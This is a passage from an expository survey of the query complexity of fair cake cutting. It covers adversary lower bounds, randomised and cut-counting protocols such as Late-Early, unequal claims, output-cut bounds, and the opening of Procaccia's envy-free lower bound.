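Suppose the first query to an agent is Cut(0, 0.4). Following the path to 0 gives the root the weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so y lies in the middle third, with 0.15 of value still to cover. This is more than half of the third's value of 0.25, so the adversary chooses the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and y falls in the middle ninth with 0.025 left. This is less than half of the ninth's value of 0.0625, so the next weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and y lies three fifths of the way across the middle leaf, at about 0.504. This leaf has one of the lowest values in the tree, even though the protocol chose the value in the query.

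Each query makes the adversary follow two paths, and all the new edges on these paths are light. Any other path from the root to a leaf branches off each of them at some node and can gain at most one new heavy edge there, because the edges further down have no weights yet. So after k queries, the adversary has revealed at most 2k heavy edges on any path.

If the protocol outputs a leaf as rich, the adversary makes all the remaining edges on the path to it light. The leaf is then poor whenever 2k is below 0.415 L − 1 − log₂ c. For exact proportionality, finding a rich leaf therefore takes at least (0.415 L − 1)/2 queries, which is of order log n. This bound is tight up to a constant factor in this game, since a protocol can find a rich leaf with 2L queries by evaluating two children at every level and following the heavy edge.

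### From one agent to n

With n agents, the adversary plays n separate games, one against the queries each agent receives. The remaining step is to get from a share, which may consist of many intervals, to a single leaf.

The model must restrict where a protocol can cut. Otherwise, with these valuations, a protocol could cut each leaf into n equal strips and give every agent one strip of every leaf. Each agent would then get exactly 1/n without any queries. Edmonds and Pruhs rule this out by requiring every interval in a share to start and end at endpoints of earlier cuts. A Cut query supplies at most two such points, so a protocol that makes Q queries can allocate at most 2Q + 1 intervals.

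Suppose an agent with a thin share of m intervals has answered k queries. If the share is rich, at least one of its intervals has a density of 1/2 or more. That interval is no wider than a leaf, so it touches at most two leaves, one of which must be rich. The protocol could then identify a rich leaf by using m Eval queries to find the interval and two more to compare the leaves, so k + m + 2 must be at least of order log n. This holds for more than half of the agents. Summed over all agents, k is at most Q and m is at most 2Q + 1, so Q must be at least of order n log n.

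Together with Even and Paz's halving protocol, this lower bound settles the deterministic query complexity of proportional division at Θ(n log n), whether or not shares must be connected. The bound is on the total number of cut and evaluation queries. The protocol that follows heavy edges down the tree uses only evaluations, and Gasarch (2026) points out in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that the theorem does not give an n log n lower bound on cuts alone.

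Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2017), in *On the Complexity of Chore Division*, apply a very similar adversary to chores, where the cake stands for unpleasant work and every agent wants little of it. The lower bound for envy-free division also uses thin shares.

### Smaller promises, and how large the bound is

Approximate fairness hardly helps a deterministic protocol. If the protocol guarantees each agent only a hundredth of her fair share, the number of heavy edges a leaf needs falls by log₂ 100, which is less than seven, regardless of the tree's height. The bound is therefore still of order n log n. This argument is stronger than the one using hidden-order instances, which become trivial as soon as each agent accepts 1/(n+1).

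Edmonds and Pruhs state that the bound is still of order n log n when c is as large as n^(1−δ), for any fixed δ above 0. Their tree, with weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, does not prove this for the whole range. Its poorest leaves are worth (1/4)^L, which is roughly n^(−1.26), so once c exceeds about n^0.26, every leaf is rich and there is nothing to search for. With 118,098 agents, this happens at c = 9. Their statement is correct, but the proof for large c comes from later work on unequal claims.

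The constant is also small. With 54 agents, the adversary cannot stop a single query from exposing a rich leaf, and the formula does not guarantee two queries in an agent's game until there are 13,122 agents. The theorem establishes how the number of queries grows, but for groups of realistic size it gives a weaker bound than the observation that every agent must answer at least once.

### Unequal claims

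Heirs are often entitled to different fractions of an estate. Let the whole number dᵢ be agent i's claim, and let D be the sum of all claims. A division is proportional if every agent i values her share at dᵢ/D or more.

Disconnected shares are unavoidable here. Suppose agent 1 has a claim of 1 and agent 2 has a claim of 3. Agent 2 values the cake evenly, while agent 1 values only a short stretch around the middle. With one output cut, agent 1 needs nearly half of the cake to get a quarter of her value, which leaves agent 2 with little more than half instead of the three quarters required. With two output cuts, agent 1 can take a quarter of the stretch and agent 2 can take everything else.

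Cseh and Fleiner (2018), in *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares*, adapt halving to this problem. Every agent marks the point that divides the cake in the ratio ⌊D/2⌋ to ⌈D/2⌉ by her own valuation. The protocol adds up the agents' claims in the order of their marks, from left to right, and cuts at the mark where the total first reaches ⌊D/2⌋. If that agent's claim takes the total past ⌊D/2⌋, she takes part on both sides, with her claim divided between them. The protocol then repeats on each side separately.

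If three agents have claims of 1, 3 and 1, for instance, each marks the cake in the ratio 2 to 3. If the cut falls at agent 2's mark, she continues on the left with a claim of 1 against agent 1's claim of 1, and on the right with a claim of 2 against agent 3's claim of 1. The left side takes two more marks and the right side four, for a total of nine including the first three.

In general, 2(n−1)⌈log₂ D⌉ marks are enough, and each mark takes at most a small constant number of queries. For ten agents whose claims add up to D = 1,000, that is 180 marks. The obvious alternative is to treat an agent with a claim of d as d agents with a claim of 1 each and run the halving protocol with 1,000 agents, which takes about 10,000 marks.

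To prove that n log D is the right order, Cseh and Fleiner use an adversary argument that does not use a tree. The answers so far divide the cake into "crumbles", and no answer distinguishes between points in the same crumble. The adversary reveals the value of every crumble. When an Eval query splits a crumble, the larger part gets all of its value. When a Cut query splits one, the adversary places the cut so that every part with any value keeps at least a third of the crumble's width. After q queries, each crumble with any value is therefore at least 1/3^q wide. The adversary can make a share worthless if it contains no such crumble in full, by putting each crumble's value into the part that the agent did not get. The argument covers shares made of any finite number of intervals, with no restriction on their endpoints.

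The hard instance has n−1 "humble" agents who claim 1 each and one "greedy" agent who claims the remaining D−n+1 and values the cake evenly. She needs a width of at least (D−n+1)/D, which leaves the humble agents an average width of at most 1/D. If humble agent i has answered qᵢ queries, her share has a width of at least 1/3^qᵢ. Because 1/3^x is convex, the average width of the humble agents' shares is at least 1/3^q, where q is the average of the qᵢ. So q must be at least log₃ D, and the humble agents together answer at least (n−1) log₃ D queries. For ten agents and D = 1,000, that is at least 57 queries.

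The same argument improves the bound for equal claims, because all n agents can then be humble agents. Their shares have an average width of at most 1/n, so the total number of queries is at least n log₃ n. Eight agents need at least 16 queries and 1,024 agents need at least 6,461, while halving uses 24 and 10,240. These lower bounds exceed the 10 and 5,533 obtained by counting orders, even though they also hold when a share can consist of several pieces. No deterministic protocol can therefore save much more than a third of halving's queries, even with such shares.

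This calculation requires only that every agent get something she values, so it holds for every c, including the range that the value-tree argument does not cover.

### A random guess

Both adversaries set the valuations after seeing what the protocol does, so they don't work against a protocol that makes random choices. Such a protocol can pick a whole number i from 0 to n−1 at random and ask an agent for her i/n-point and her (i+1)/n-point. The interval between the two points is worth exactly 1/n to her. There are n such intervals, and fewer than half of them can be wider than 2/n, so the chosen interval is thin and rich with probability above 1/2. On average, the protocol needs fewer than four Cut queries to find a thin rich piece, however large n is.

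The guess has to be random in value, not in position. The journal version of the paper describes it as a random interval of width 1/n, while the version that Edmonds and Pruhs keep online uses the two value points, and only the latter works. If a protocol picks a leaf of the value tree at random by position, each edge on the path is heavy with probability 1/3. If it picks a point at random by value, it enters the heavy child with probability 1/2 at each level. A rich leaf in a tall tree needs heavy edges on about 41.5% of its path, so picking by value usually finds one and picking by position rarely does.

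Finding thin rich pieces quickly is not enough to divide the cake, because the pieces found for different agents may overlap. But the deterministic proof relies only on these pieces being hard to find, so it fails when they can be found quickly.

### When agents cut imprecisely

A random choice by value relies on exact answers to Cut queries, but heirs dividing furniture, for example, are unlikely to know its exact value. Edmonds and Pruhs therefore introduce approximate queries. An agent asked for an interval worth α may return any interval whose value is within a factor of 1+ε of α. For a constant ε, every randomised protocol then needs Ω(n log n) queries, even if agents answer Eval queries exactly and the protocol guarantees each of them only a constant fraction of her fair share.

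The proof uses Yao's principle, with the heavy edge below each node chosen at random. When a Cut query is approximate, the adversary can stop early. It follows two paths, as before, and then reveals all the weights in the first 2 + log₂(1/ε) levels below one node on the way to the answer (five levels when ε = 1/8). Below that depth every node is worth less than the permitted error, so any point under the correct node is an acceptable answer, and the reply gives no information about the heavy edges further down.

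The proof measures progress by giving a node at depth d with q heavy edges above it the score (11/4)q − d. The root scores 0. On a typical path a third of the edges are heavy, so the score falls by 1/12 per level. A rich leaf needs a score that grows in proportion to L, because more than 4/11 of its edges must be heavy. In expectation, one query raises the best score found so far by at most a constant plus twice the number of levels revealed. An agent who has answered fewer than some constant times log n / log(1/ε) queries therefore has a probability of at least 3/4 of not getting a thin rich share. If the total number of queries is too small, more than three quarters of the agents have answered that few, and with high probability more than half of all agents go without a thin rich share, which is impossible in a fair division.

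Imprecise answers also weaken the protocols. In halving, the errors compound from round to round, so with errors of 1% and 1,024 agents, ten rounds can reduce a share to about 90% of the fair amount. If the error is only 1/log n, shares stay within a constant factor of the fair amount for every n. The lower bound is then n log n / log log n, so halving is at most a factor of log log n from the best possible.

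### Linearly many queries for a fraction of a fair share

With exact Cut queries, a randomised protocol can use fewer queries than halving if the agents accept less than their fair shares. *Balanced Allocations of Cake* (Edmonds and Pruhs, 2006) gives one that uses O(n) queries on average and guarantees each agent a constant fraction of her fair share.

For each agent, the cake consists of αn candidate pieces that she values at 1/(αn) each, where α is a constant. The protocol draws four of them at random for each agent, which takes at most eight Cut queries. It then tries to keep one piece per agent so that no point of the cake lies in more than two kept pieces. If it succeeds, the ends of the kept pieces divide the cake into O(n) parts, each wanted by at most two agents. Two agents who want the same part split it by cut-and-choose. Every agent ends up with at least half the value of her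 piece, or 1/(2αn), usually in several intervals. If no suitable choice exists, the protocol draws again.

Most of the paper proves that a suitable choice exists with constant probability. If all agents value the cake evenly, the problem resembles throwing n balls at random into αn bins. With one throw per ball, the fullest bin gets about log n / log log n balls. Choosing between two throws for each ball reduces this to a constant. When valuations differ, one agent's wide piece may overlap the pieces of many others. If agent 1 keeps a piece that overlaps one of agent 2's, agent 2 has to keep her other piece, which may overlap one of agent 3's. This becomes a problem when such a chain of forced choices returns to the agent who started it.

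With two random pieces per agent, the number of cases in which one piece overlaps two others can be of order n². So the proof starts with two pairs of pieces per agent and keeps from each pair the piece that overlaps fewer of the other agents' candidates, which reduces the expected number to order n. This makes long chains that return to their start unlikely. Short ones remain, where one piece overlaps both of another agent's pieces, and the proof handles these by dividing the agents into two groups. The kept pieces within each group do not overlap, so no point of the cake lies in more than two of them. Counting overlaps with all candidates would take many queries, but the protocol can search through the 4ⁿ possible choices because the model counts queries but not computation.

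A larger constant α makes the protocol faster, because each attempt is more likely to succeed, but it guarantees each player a smaller share. By the bounds in the proof, the success rate per attempt is at least 26% for α = 20 and 95% for α = 40, while the guarantee falls from 1/40 to 1/80 of a fair share. A deterministic protocol needs Ω(n log n) queries for the same guarantee, so randomised protocols can achieve approximate fairness with asymptotically fewer queries than deterministic ones.

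Some referees objected that making failure very unlikely would take about log n repetitions, which would cancel the advantage over halving. Edmonds, Pruhs and Solanki answered them in 2008, in *Confidently Cutting a Cake into Approximately Fair Pieces*, by running the protocol twice and dropping the agents who cause trouble in each run. A given agent causes trouble in one run with probability O(1/n) and in both with probability O(1/n²), so the probability that at least one agent ends up without a piece is O(1/n). The drawback is that up to four kept pieces may now overlap at a point.

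The protocol also assumes honest agents, which matters more here than for deterministic protocols. An agent asked for only a few random pieces can place them all in a crowded part of the cake, and her answers will still fit some valuation. Small errors in the Cut answers are harmless if they do not depend on the value requested. The lower bound for imprecise cuts therefore relies on errors that an opponent chooses after seeing that value.

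### The open case

These results do not determine how many queries a randomised protocol needs for exact proportionality when shares may be disconnected. Halving gives an upper bound of O(n log n), but the matching randomised lower bound applies only to connected shares, and the only lower bound that also covers disconnected shares is linear. The O(n) protocol does not help, because it guarantees each player only a constant fraction of a proportional share.

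It is unknown whether a linear number of queries is enough for randomised proportional protocols that allow disconnected shares. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Arndt and colleagues list this as one of the two most important open questions about proportional division, and remark that the deterministic argument for disconnected shares "does not seem to readily extend" to randomised protocols. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (November 2026) gives a lower bound that allows both randomness and shares made of any finite number of intervals. But the bound is for exact envy-freeness, which is a stronger condition, so a proportional protocol could still use fewer queries.

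## Counting cuts alone: a linear number is enough

Steinhaus asked in 1948 how few cuts a fair division needs. The n log n bounds do not settle this question because they also count Eval queries. When only Cut queries count, halving is not the best protocol, but no one proved this for deterministic protocols until 2026. The exact numbers of cuts for very small groups, and a linear bound for nearly fair shares, were known much earlier.

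### Three, four and five agents

Three Cut queries are enough for three agents using the traditional form of last diminisher. Agent 1 cuts a piece, and agent 2 may trim it. Agent 3 does not trim the piece but takes it if it is worth at least 1/3 to her. Otherwise, it goes to whoever cut it last. The other two agents split the rest by cut-and-choose, which uses the third cut.

Two Cut queries are not enough, and Gasarch, in *Number of Cuts*, gives a short proof. Two cuts make three pieces, so each agent gets exactly one. Say agent 1 makes the first cut. The adversary has agents 2 and 3 value both parts at 1/2. The second cut divides one of these parts, and there are two cases:

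- Agent 1 cuts again. The adversary has agents 2 and 3 value the two new pieces at 1/4 each. Only the uncut part is worth 1/3 to them, and they cannot both have it.
- Agent 2 or 3 makes the cut, say agent 2. The part was worth 1/2 to her, so she values one of the new pieces at 1/4 or less. The adversary makes this piece worth 1/4 to agent 3 and nothing to agent 1. Somebody has to take it, and nobody values it at 1/3.

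Even and Paz found a four-cut protocol for four agents. Four is the minimum, since n−1 cuts are never enough for n ≥ 3 agents. In 1997, Webb found a six-cut protocol for five agents and proved that five cuts are too few. For four or more agents, the general protocols use more cuts than necessary. Their figures below come from the formulas of Magdon-Ismail and colleagues.

| Agents | Fewest Cut queries possible | Halving | Last diminisher |
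|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

### The best guarantee with n−1 cuts

In both cases of the three-agent argument, some agent gets 1/4 or less, so two cuts cannot guarantee three agents more than 1/4 each. Krumke, Lipmann and colleagues proved in *How to Cut a Cake almost Fairly* (2002) that the largest share n−1 cuts can guarantee each of n agents is 1/(2n−2), and that a protocol can reach it. Woeginger and Sgall credit the same result to Robertson and Webb (1995).

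Krumke and colleagues call a piece dangerous if at most one agent values it at more than 1/(n−1). Whenever an agent cuts a piece, their adversary makes the part she prefers dangerous. It has every other agent value that part at 1/(n−1), or at the value of the whole piece to them if that is less, and assign the rest of the piece's value to the other part.

A protocol that guarantees everyone more than 1/(2n−2) cannot cut a dangerous piece. If the cutter values the piece at 1/(n−1) or less, she values one of the new parts at 1/(2n−2) or less, and the adversary makes this part worthless to everyone else. If she values the piece at more than 1/(n−1), all the others value it at 1/(n−1) or less. The adversary then has them value the two parts equally, so each part is worth at most 1/(2n−2) to them, and at least one part must go to one of them. There is never more than one piece that is not dangerous,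 and after k cuts it is worth at most (n−k−1)/(n−1) to anyone. After n−2 cuts this bound is 1/(n−1), so every piece is dangerous, but the protocol still has one cut to make.

In a three-agent protocol that reaches the limit, agent 1 first cuts the cake in half. If agents 2 and 3 prefer the same half, they split it by cut-and-choose and agent 1 takes the other half. If they prefer different halves, agent 2 takes hers, and agents 1 and 3 split the other by cut-and-choose. Everyone gets at least 1/4 with two cuts.

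With more agents, one agent cuts and each of the others names the size of the largest group in which she would share the left part. This number is n−1 times her value for the left part, rounded up. The protocol then forms a left group and a right group so that everyone in the left group has named at least that group's size and everyone in the right group has named at most that same number. Suppose an agent values the left part at v and joins a left group of m ≥ 2 agents. By induction she gets at least v/(2m−2), which is more than 1/(2n−2) because m−1 is less than (n−1)v. The calculation for the right group is similar.

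Gasarch shows that three cuts cannot guarantee four agents more than 1/5 each, gives a protocol that guarantees 1/6, and leaves open what the best possible guarantee is. It is 1/6, by the theorem of Krumke and colleagues. Their theorem also implies that using more than n−1 cuts can raise the guarantee by at most a factor of two, since no protocol can guarantee every agent more than 1/n.

### Nearly fair shares

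A linear number of cuts can guarantee each agent a share arbitrarily close to 1/n. Woeginger and Sgall's protocol guarantees each agent (1−ε)/n with at most 2t(n−1) Cut queries, where t is 1/ε rounded up. It resembles halving, but only 2t agents mark their half-points, however large the group is. The protocol then cuts at the t-th mark from the left, and everyone evaluates the left part.

The protocol then ranks the agents by how much they value the left part, sends the top m there, and sends the rest to the right part. It chooses m so that each agent sent left values the left part at more than (m−1)/(n−1), and each agent sent right values the right part at (n−m−1)/(n−1) or more. An agent who shares with m−1 others should have m/n of the cake, which is more than (m−1)/(n−1), so she may lose a little at every split. The loss would be serious in a very small group, but each group has at least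 t members because at least t agents value each part at 1/2 or more. Groups of fewer than 2t agents switch to ordinary halving, which causes no loss.

For a guarantee of 90% of a fair share to 1,024 agents, t is 10 and the formula gives an upper bound of 20,460 cuts, more than the 9,217 that halving needs for exact fairness. But this bound is loose. Every group has at least ten members, so there are at most about n/10 splits, which take 20 cuts each, or about 2n in total. Halving the remaining groups, each with fewer than 20 agents, takes less than 4.4 cuts per agent. The total is therefore below 6,600 cuts, with up to about 105,000 evaluations.

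### The conjecture of 1984

Even and Paz conjectured that no deterministic protocol could achieve exact fairness with O(n) cuts. In their 1998 textbook, Robertson and Webb wrote that they "would place our money against finding a substantial improvement" on n log₂ n.

The conjecture left out randomised protocols because Even and Paz already had one that uses O(n) cuts on average. A halving step only requires finding the middle mark and which agents are on each side of it. A randomised protocol can pick an agent at random, have her mark her half-point, and have the others evaluate the cake to the left of it. Anyone who values that part at less than 1/2 has her half-point further right. These evaluations, which don't count as cuts, show on which side of the mark the middle half-point lies. The protocol then picks the next agent at random from those on that side, and repeats this until it finds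 the middle half-point. On average each cut eliminates a constant fraction of the candidates, so O(log n) cuts are enough where ordinary halving uses n.

This makes the total linear because most groups are small. With 1,024 agents, the first group takes 10 units (log₂ 1,024), the two groups of 512 take 9 each, and so on down to 512 pairs at 1 each. These add up to 2,036 units, or about two per agent, and the average stays below two for any number of agents.

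The randomised protocol reduces the number of cuts but not the number of queries, since it still makes on the order of n log n evaluations. When shares must be connected, the randomised lower bound of Arndt and colleagues shows that this is unavoidable.

If the protocol chooses agents deterministically instead of at random, an adversary can place each chosen agent's half-point at one end of those of the remaining candidates, so that each cut eliminates only that agent. Finding the middle mark then takes on the order of n cuts again.

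### From a failed proof to a protocol

Arndt and colleagues set out to prove the conjecture but refuted it in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, which will appear at the algorithms conference SODA in 2027. They began with the hidden-order instances, in which only one left-to-right order of the agents is fair. For these they proved a lower bound of order n log n on cuts alone, but it covers only position-oriented protocols, such as last diminisher and halving, which make all their queries about j/n-points for one value of j before moving to another. Arndt and colleagues suspect that others had noticed this bound before, and that it may have partly motivated the conjecture.

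The bound did not extend to protocols that ask the same agent several Cut queries in a row. In a hidden-order instance, such a protocol can find one agent's place by binary search with about log n cuts. It can then use uncounted evaluations to split the others into those before her and those after, as Woeginger and Sgall did.

A plain binary search still takes too many cuts. If every agent turned out to be at the end of her group, each search would take about log n cuts and shrink the group by only one agent, for a total of order n log n. Arndt and colleagues therefore use a doubling search. It tests places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, counted from both ends of the group, until it passes the right place, and then runs a binary search between the last two places tested. Finding the agent who is j-th from the nearer end takes O(log j) cuts (and a constant number when j is 1). A very uneven split makes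 little progress but also takes few cuts, so O(n) cuts solve all the hidden-order instances, compared with Woeginger and Sgall's O(n log log n).

### Late, early, inside and outside agents

A similar search works for arbitrary valuations, even though they have no hidden order. An agent is early at j if her j/n-point is among the j leftmost such points, and late at j otherwise. If we divided the agents into groups of j and n−j as in halving, the early agents would go left and the late ones right. Every agent is late at 0 and early at n. So each agent is late at some j and early at j+1, and a doubling search can find such a j. The piece between her j/n-point and her (j+1)/n-point is worth 1/n to her.

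Suppose agent p takes this piece, and j agents are to share the cake to its left and n−j−1 the cake to its right. Every other agent also has a stretch of cake between her own j/n-point and (j+1)/n-point. Where she can go depends on how this stretch lies relative to p's piece:

- If her stretch starts and ends further left than p's piece, she values the cake to the left of the piece at j/n or more and can join the left group.
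- If it starts and ends further right, she values the cake to the right of the piece at (n−j−1)/n or more and can join the right group.
- If her stretch contains p's piece, she is an outside agent and can join either group.
- If p's piece contains her stretch, she is an inside agent. The piece is worth more than 1/n to her, and she may value the cake on each side at less than she needs to join that group.

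There are at least as many outside agents as inside agents. Because p is late at j, at least j agents have j/n-points to the left of hers, and these are the agents who can only go left and the outside agents. Because p is early at j+1, at most j agents have (j+1)/n-points to the left of hers, and these are the agents who can only go left and the inside agents.

If there are no inside agents, p takes her piece, enough outside agents join the left group to bring it to j, and everyone else goes right. In the hidden-order instances, the protocol can always find a piece with no inside agents. In general, every candidate piece may have some. But an outside agent can go either way, so the instance has more than one fair solution, and Arndt and colleagues use this freedom to accommodate the inside agents.

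### One split with five agents

Suppose five agents have the following marks, and each agent's value is spread evenly between neighbouring marks.

| Agent | 1/5-point | 2/5-point | 3/5-point | 4/5-point | Stretch from 2/5 to 3/5, relative to agent 1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | further left |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 | inside |
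| 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.85 | outside |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | outside |

The protocol, which Arndt and colleagues call Late-Early, picks two agents to search with, here agents 1 and 2. It first checks whether either can take a piece from one end of the cake. Neither can, because neither has the leftmost 1/5-point or the rightmost 4/5-point. Agent 1's 2/5-point is fourth from the left, so she is late at 2. Her 3/5-point is third from the left, so she is early at 3. Agent 2 is also early at 3. The search therefore stops at j = 2, and agent 1's piece runs from 0.40 to 0.60.

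If agent 1 took this piece, two agents would share the cake on each side, and they would need to value that side at 2/5 or more. Agent 3 values each side at only 0.35.

Late-Early instead cuts only at 0.40 and leaves agent 1's piece in the cake still to be divided. Agent 2 and one of the outside agents, say agent 4, share the left part, which they value at 0.52 and 0.425. Agents 1, 3 and 5 share the right part. Agents 1 and 3 value it at 0.60 and 0.65, which is enough for three shares of 1/5, but agent 5 values it at only 0.55.

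A fair division of the right part still exists. Agent 3 can take the stretch from 0.40 to 0.525, which is worth 1/5 to her. Agents 1 and 5 value the rest at 0.475 and 0.4875, both more than the 2/5 that two agents need. The order matters because if agent 5 took the first piece from the left, that piece would have to reach 0.75, and agent 1 would value the remainder at only 0.25.

### A weaker condition on the groups

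Last diminisher and halving keep every group in what Arndt and colleagues call abundance: if k agents share a part of the cake, each of them values it at k/n or more. Late-Early maintains a weaker condition, called subsistence. At least one agent in the group must be a full agent, and the part must contain a point s such that

- every full agent values the whole part at k/n or more, and the cake to the left of s at 1/n or more;
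- every other agent values the cake to the right of s at (k−1)/n or more.

In the example, agents 1 and 3 are the full agents of the right group, and s is 0.60. A group that meets this condition can always divide its part fairly. Each full agent has a piece that starts at the left end and is worth 1/n to her. The full agent whose piece is shortest takes it, and it ends at or before s. The other full agents value her piece at 1/n or less, and the remaining agents still have everything to the right of s, so the group is then in abundance.

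The protocol can go on splitting the group instead of removing this piece straight away. The left half of a group in subsistence may again contain agents who are short of value at the left end, so it needs a full agent of its own, which is why the protocol searches with two. It looks for a j at which at least one of them is late, while both are early at j+1. It cuts at the further right of their two marks for j, and sends the agent who made that mark to the right group and the other to the left. Any inside agents also go right, as full agents. If a group has only one full agent, she takes her piece from the left end at once.

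### Counting the queries

Let C(n) be the largest number of Cut queries that Late-Early makes for n agents. A split into groups of j and n−j costs at most c(1 + ln min(j, n−j)) cuts for some constant c, so

C(n) ≤ max over j of [ C(j) + C(n−j) + c(1 + ln min(j, n−j)) ].

It follows by induction that C(n) ≤ an − a ln n − a, with a = 4c. For n = 1 both sides are 0. For larger n, let j be the size of the smaller group. The induction hypothesis bounds the cuts by

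an − 2a − a ln j − a ln(n−j) + c + c ln j.

Because n−j is at least n/2, ln(n−j) is more than ln n − 0.7, so the bound is at most an − a ln n − 1.3a − (a−c) ln j + c. With a = 4c, the extra 0.3a is more than c, and (a−c) ln j is not negative, so the claim also holds for n. The number of cuts is therefore O(n), which refutes the conjecture.

The constant matters for small groups. The single split in the example takes seven Cut queries, four to check the ends and three to find j, while Webb's protocol divides the whole cake among five agents with six.

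The protocol also makes O(n²) evaluations in total. Finding out whether one agent is early or late at j requires everyone else in the group to evaluate her mark, so a split of n agents takes O(n log min(j, n−j)) evaluations. The worst case is of order n² because a group may shrink by one agent at a time, with almost everyone in it evaluating a mark each time.

This is why Late-Early does not contradict the n log n lower bounds, which count cuts and evaluations together. It can use on the order of n² queries in total, so it improves on halving only if evaluations count for much less than cuts. An algorithm still needs information even when evaluations are not counted, but it can get more of it from evaluations and less from cuts.

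### How few evaluations can accompany O(n) cuts

The Edmonds–Pruhs bound applies to the total number of cuts and evaluations, so a deterministic protocol with O(n) cuts needs at least on the order of n log n evaluations. Late-Early uses O(n²) evaluations. Arndt and colleagues ask where the true number lies between these two, and think that a protocol with O(n) cuts and O(n log n) evaluations would arguably complete the theory of deterministic proportional division.

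In August 2026, the computer scientist Nisarg Shah announced a deterministic protocol that comes close. He found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. For every fixed ε > 0, it uses O(n) cuts and O(n^(1+ε)) evaluations, with constants that depend on ε. Shah said he would make the manuscript easier to read before releasing it, and Arndt and colleagues could not find a public proof in October. If the result holds, O(n) cuts do not require n² evaluations, but a gap remains between n log n and n^(1+ε).

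Woeginger and Sgall had asked a similar question about their nearly fair protocol, which also uses O(n) cuts and O(n²) evaluations. They wanted to know whether O(n log n) evaluations would be enough.

### When the division itself needs more cuts

A proportional division never needs more than n−1 output cuts. Stricter conditions on the shares can raise this number. The resulting lower bounds hold for any method of finding the division, including moving-knife procedures.

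If every share must also have length exactly 1/n, the number of cuts needed rises from n−1 to 2n−2. The lower bound of Kawase and colleagues uses agents with identical valuations, who value only the stretch from 0 to 1/n, uniformly. Each agent needs at least 1/n of this stretch, and since there are n agents, each gets exactly 1/n of it, a length of 1/n². The rest of her share must come from the worthless part of the cake. All n agents therefore have some cake on each side of the point 1/n, and separating them takes at least n−1 cuts on each side.

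Kawase and colleagues show that 2n−2 cuts are always enough by splitting the agents into r equal groups, where r is a prime power that divides n. By a theorem from topology on splitting necklaces, 2r−2 cuts can divide the cake into r parts of equal length so that n/r agents can be assigned to each part and still get fair shares from it. Each group then divides its part in the same way. For six agents and r = 2, the first step takes two cuts and each group of three takes four more, for a total of 2·6−2 = 10. If the equal-length shares must also be envy-free, 2n−2 cuts are still enough when n is a prime power. For other n, the best upper bound is O(n^1.525).

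Magdon-Ismail and colleagues studied two conditions under which the number of output cuts grows quadratically. A division is strongly envy-free if every agent values her own share strictly more than any other share. It is super envy-free if every agent values each of the other shares at 1/n or less. For some valuations, a strongly envy-free division exists but needs on the order of 0.086n² cuts. For others, a super envy-free division needs on the order of 0.25n². With 100 agents, these are 860 and 2,500 cuts, compared with 99 for a proportional division.

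Strongly envy-free divisions do not always exist, since two agents with identical valuations cannot each prefer their own share. Noga Alon proved in 1987 that n(n−1) cuts are enough to divide any cake into n shares that every agent values at exactly 1/n. A super envy-free division therefore always exists, and the quadratic lower bound for super envy-freeness is tight up to a constant factor.

In a talk on the paper, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues sketched the idea behind the bound for strong envy-freeness. Each agent has a gap in her valuation, and the others need pieces of cake from that gap. If two agents agree about all the cake outside their own two gaps, and neither gets any cake from the other's gap, they cannot both prefer their own shares. In the paper's instances, each agent needs on the order of n separate pieces, so there are on the order of n² pieces in total.

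Procaccia points out that these proofs are fairly simple because the valuations force each agent's share into many separate intervals. The same approach cannot work for ordinary envy-freeness, because an envy-free division with n−1 output cuts always exists. A lower bound for envy-free protocols has to be based on the number of queries needed to find such a division.

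## Envy-free division: at least n² queries

An envy-free division of the whole cake is also proportional, so the n log n lower bound applies to envy-freeness too. For several years nobody had a better bound, even though halving divides a cake proportionally among any number of agents and no one in 2009 knew a bounded envy-free protocol for more than three. That year Procaccia proved that every deterministic envy-free protocol needs at least on the order of n² queries, which was the first proof that envy-freeness is harder to achieve than proportionality.

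His argument uses the thin shares of Edmonds and Pruhs but not their value tree. The adversary answers every query as if the agent valued the whole cake uniformly. The main task of the proof is to show that these answers give the protocol little information.

### What the protocol knows about an agent

When Procaccia's adversary answers a query, it also reveals the agent's values for the cake on either side of the queried interval. The points given in or returned by the agent's queries therefore divide the cake into neighbouring intervals of known value. These are the smallest intervals whose value to the agent is known, and Procaccia calls them the agent's active intervals.

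At the start, the only active interval is the whole cake, worth 1. Suppose the protocol asks an agent for her value of the left half, and she answers 0.5. It then asks Cut(1/3, 1/2), and she answers 3/4. The adversary also reveals that the cake to the left of 1/3 is worth 0.3 to her and the cake to the right of 3/4 is worth 0.2. She now has four active intervals.

| Active interval | Value to the agent | How the protocol knows |
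|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.3 | the adversary reveals it |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.3 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 0.2 | the adversary reveals it |

A query involves two points, and each point splits at most one active interval in two. Each query therefore adds at most two active intervals, so an agent who has answered t queries has at most 2t+1.

The answers so far do not determine how value is spread inside an active interval. Each answer gives the total value of some consecutive complete active intervals, so moving value around within one interval changes none of the answers. Any smaller piece of an active interval may therefore hold all of the interval's value, none of it, or anything in between.

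If agents must answer a Cut query with the leftmost possible point, the adversary cannot empty the cake just to the left of a named point, because an earlier point would then be the correct answer. It can instead leave a thin layer of value everywhere. The proof below relies only on strict inequalities, so a thin enough layer does not affect it.

### Critical shares

Suppose the protocol stops and announces a division. The guaranteed value of an agent's share is the sum of her values for the active intervals that lie completely inside it. The share may be worth more to her, but this isn't guaranteed, because an active interval that is only partly inside the share could have all its value in the part outside.

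Procaccia calls a share critical for an agent if its guaranteed value is at least her value for each active interval. In an envy-free division, every agent must receive a share critical for her.

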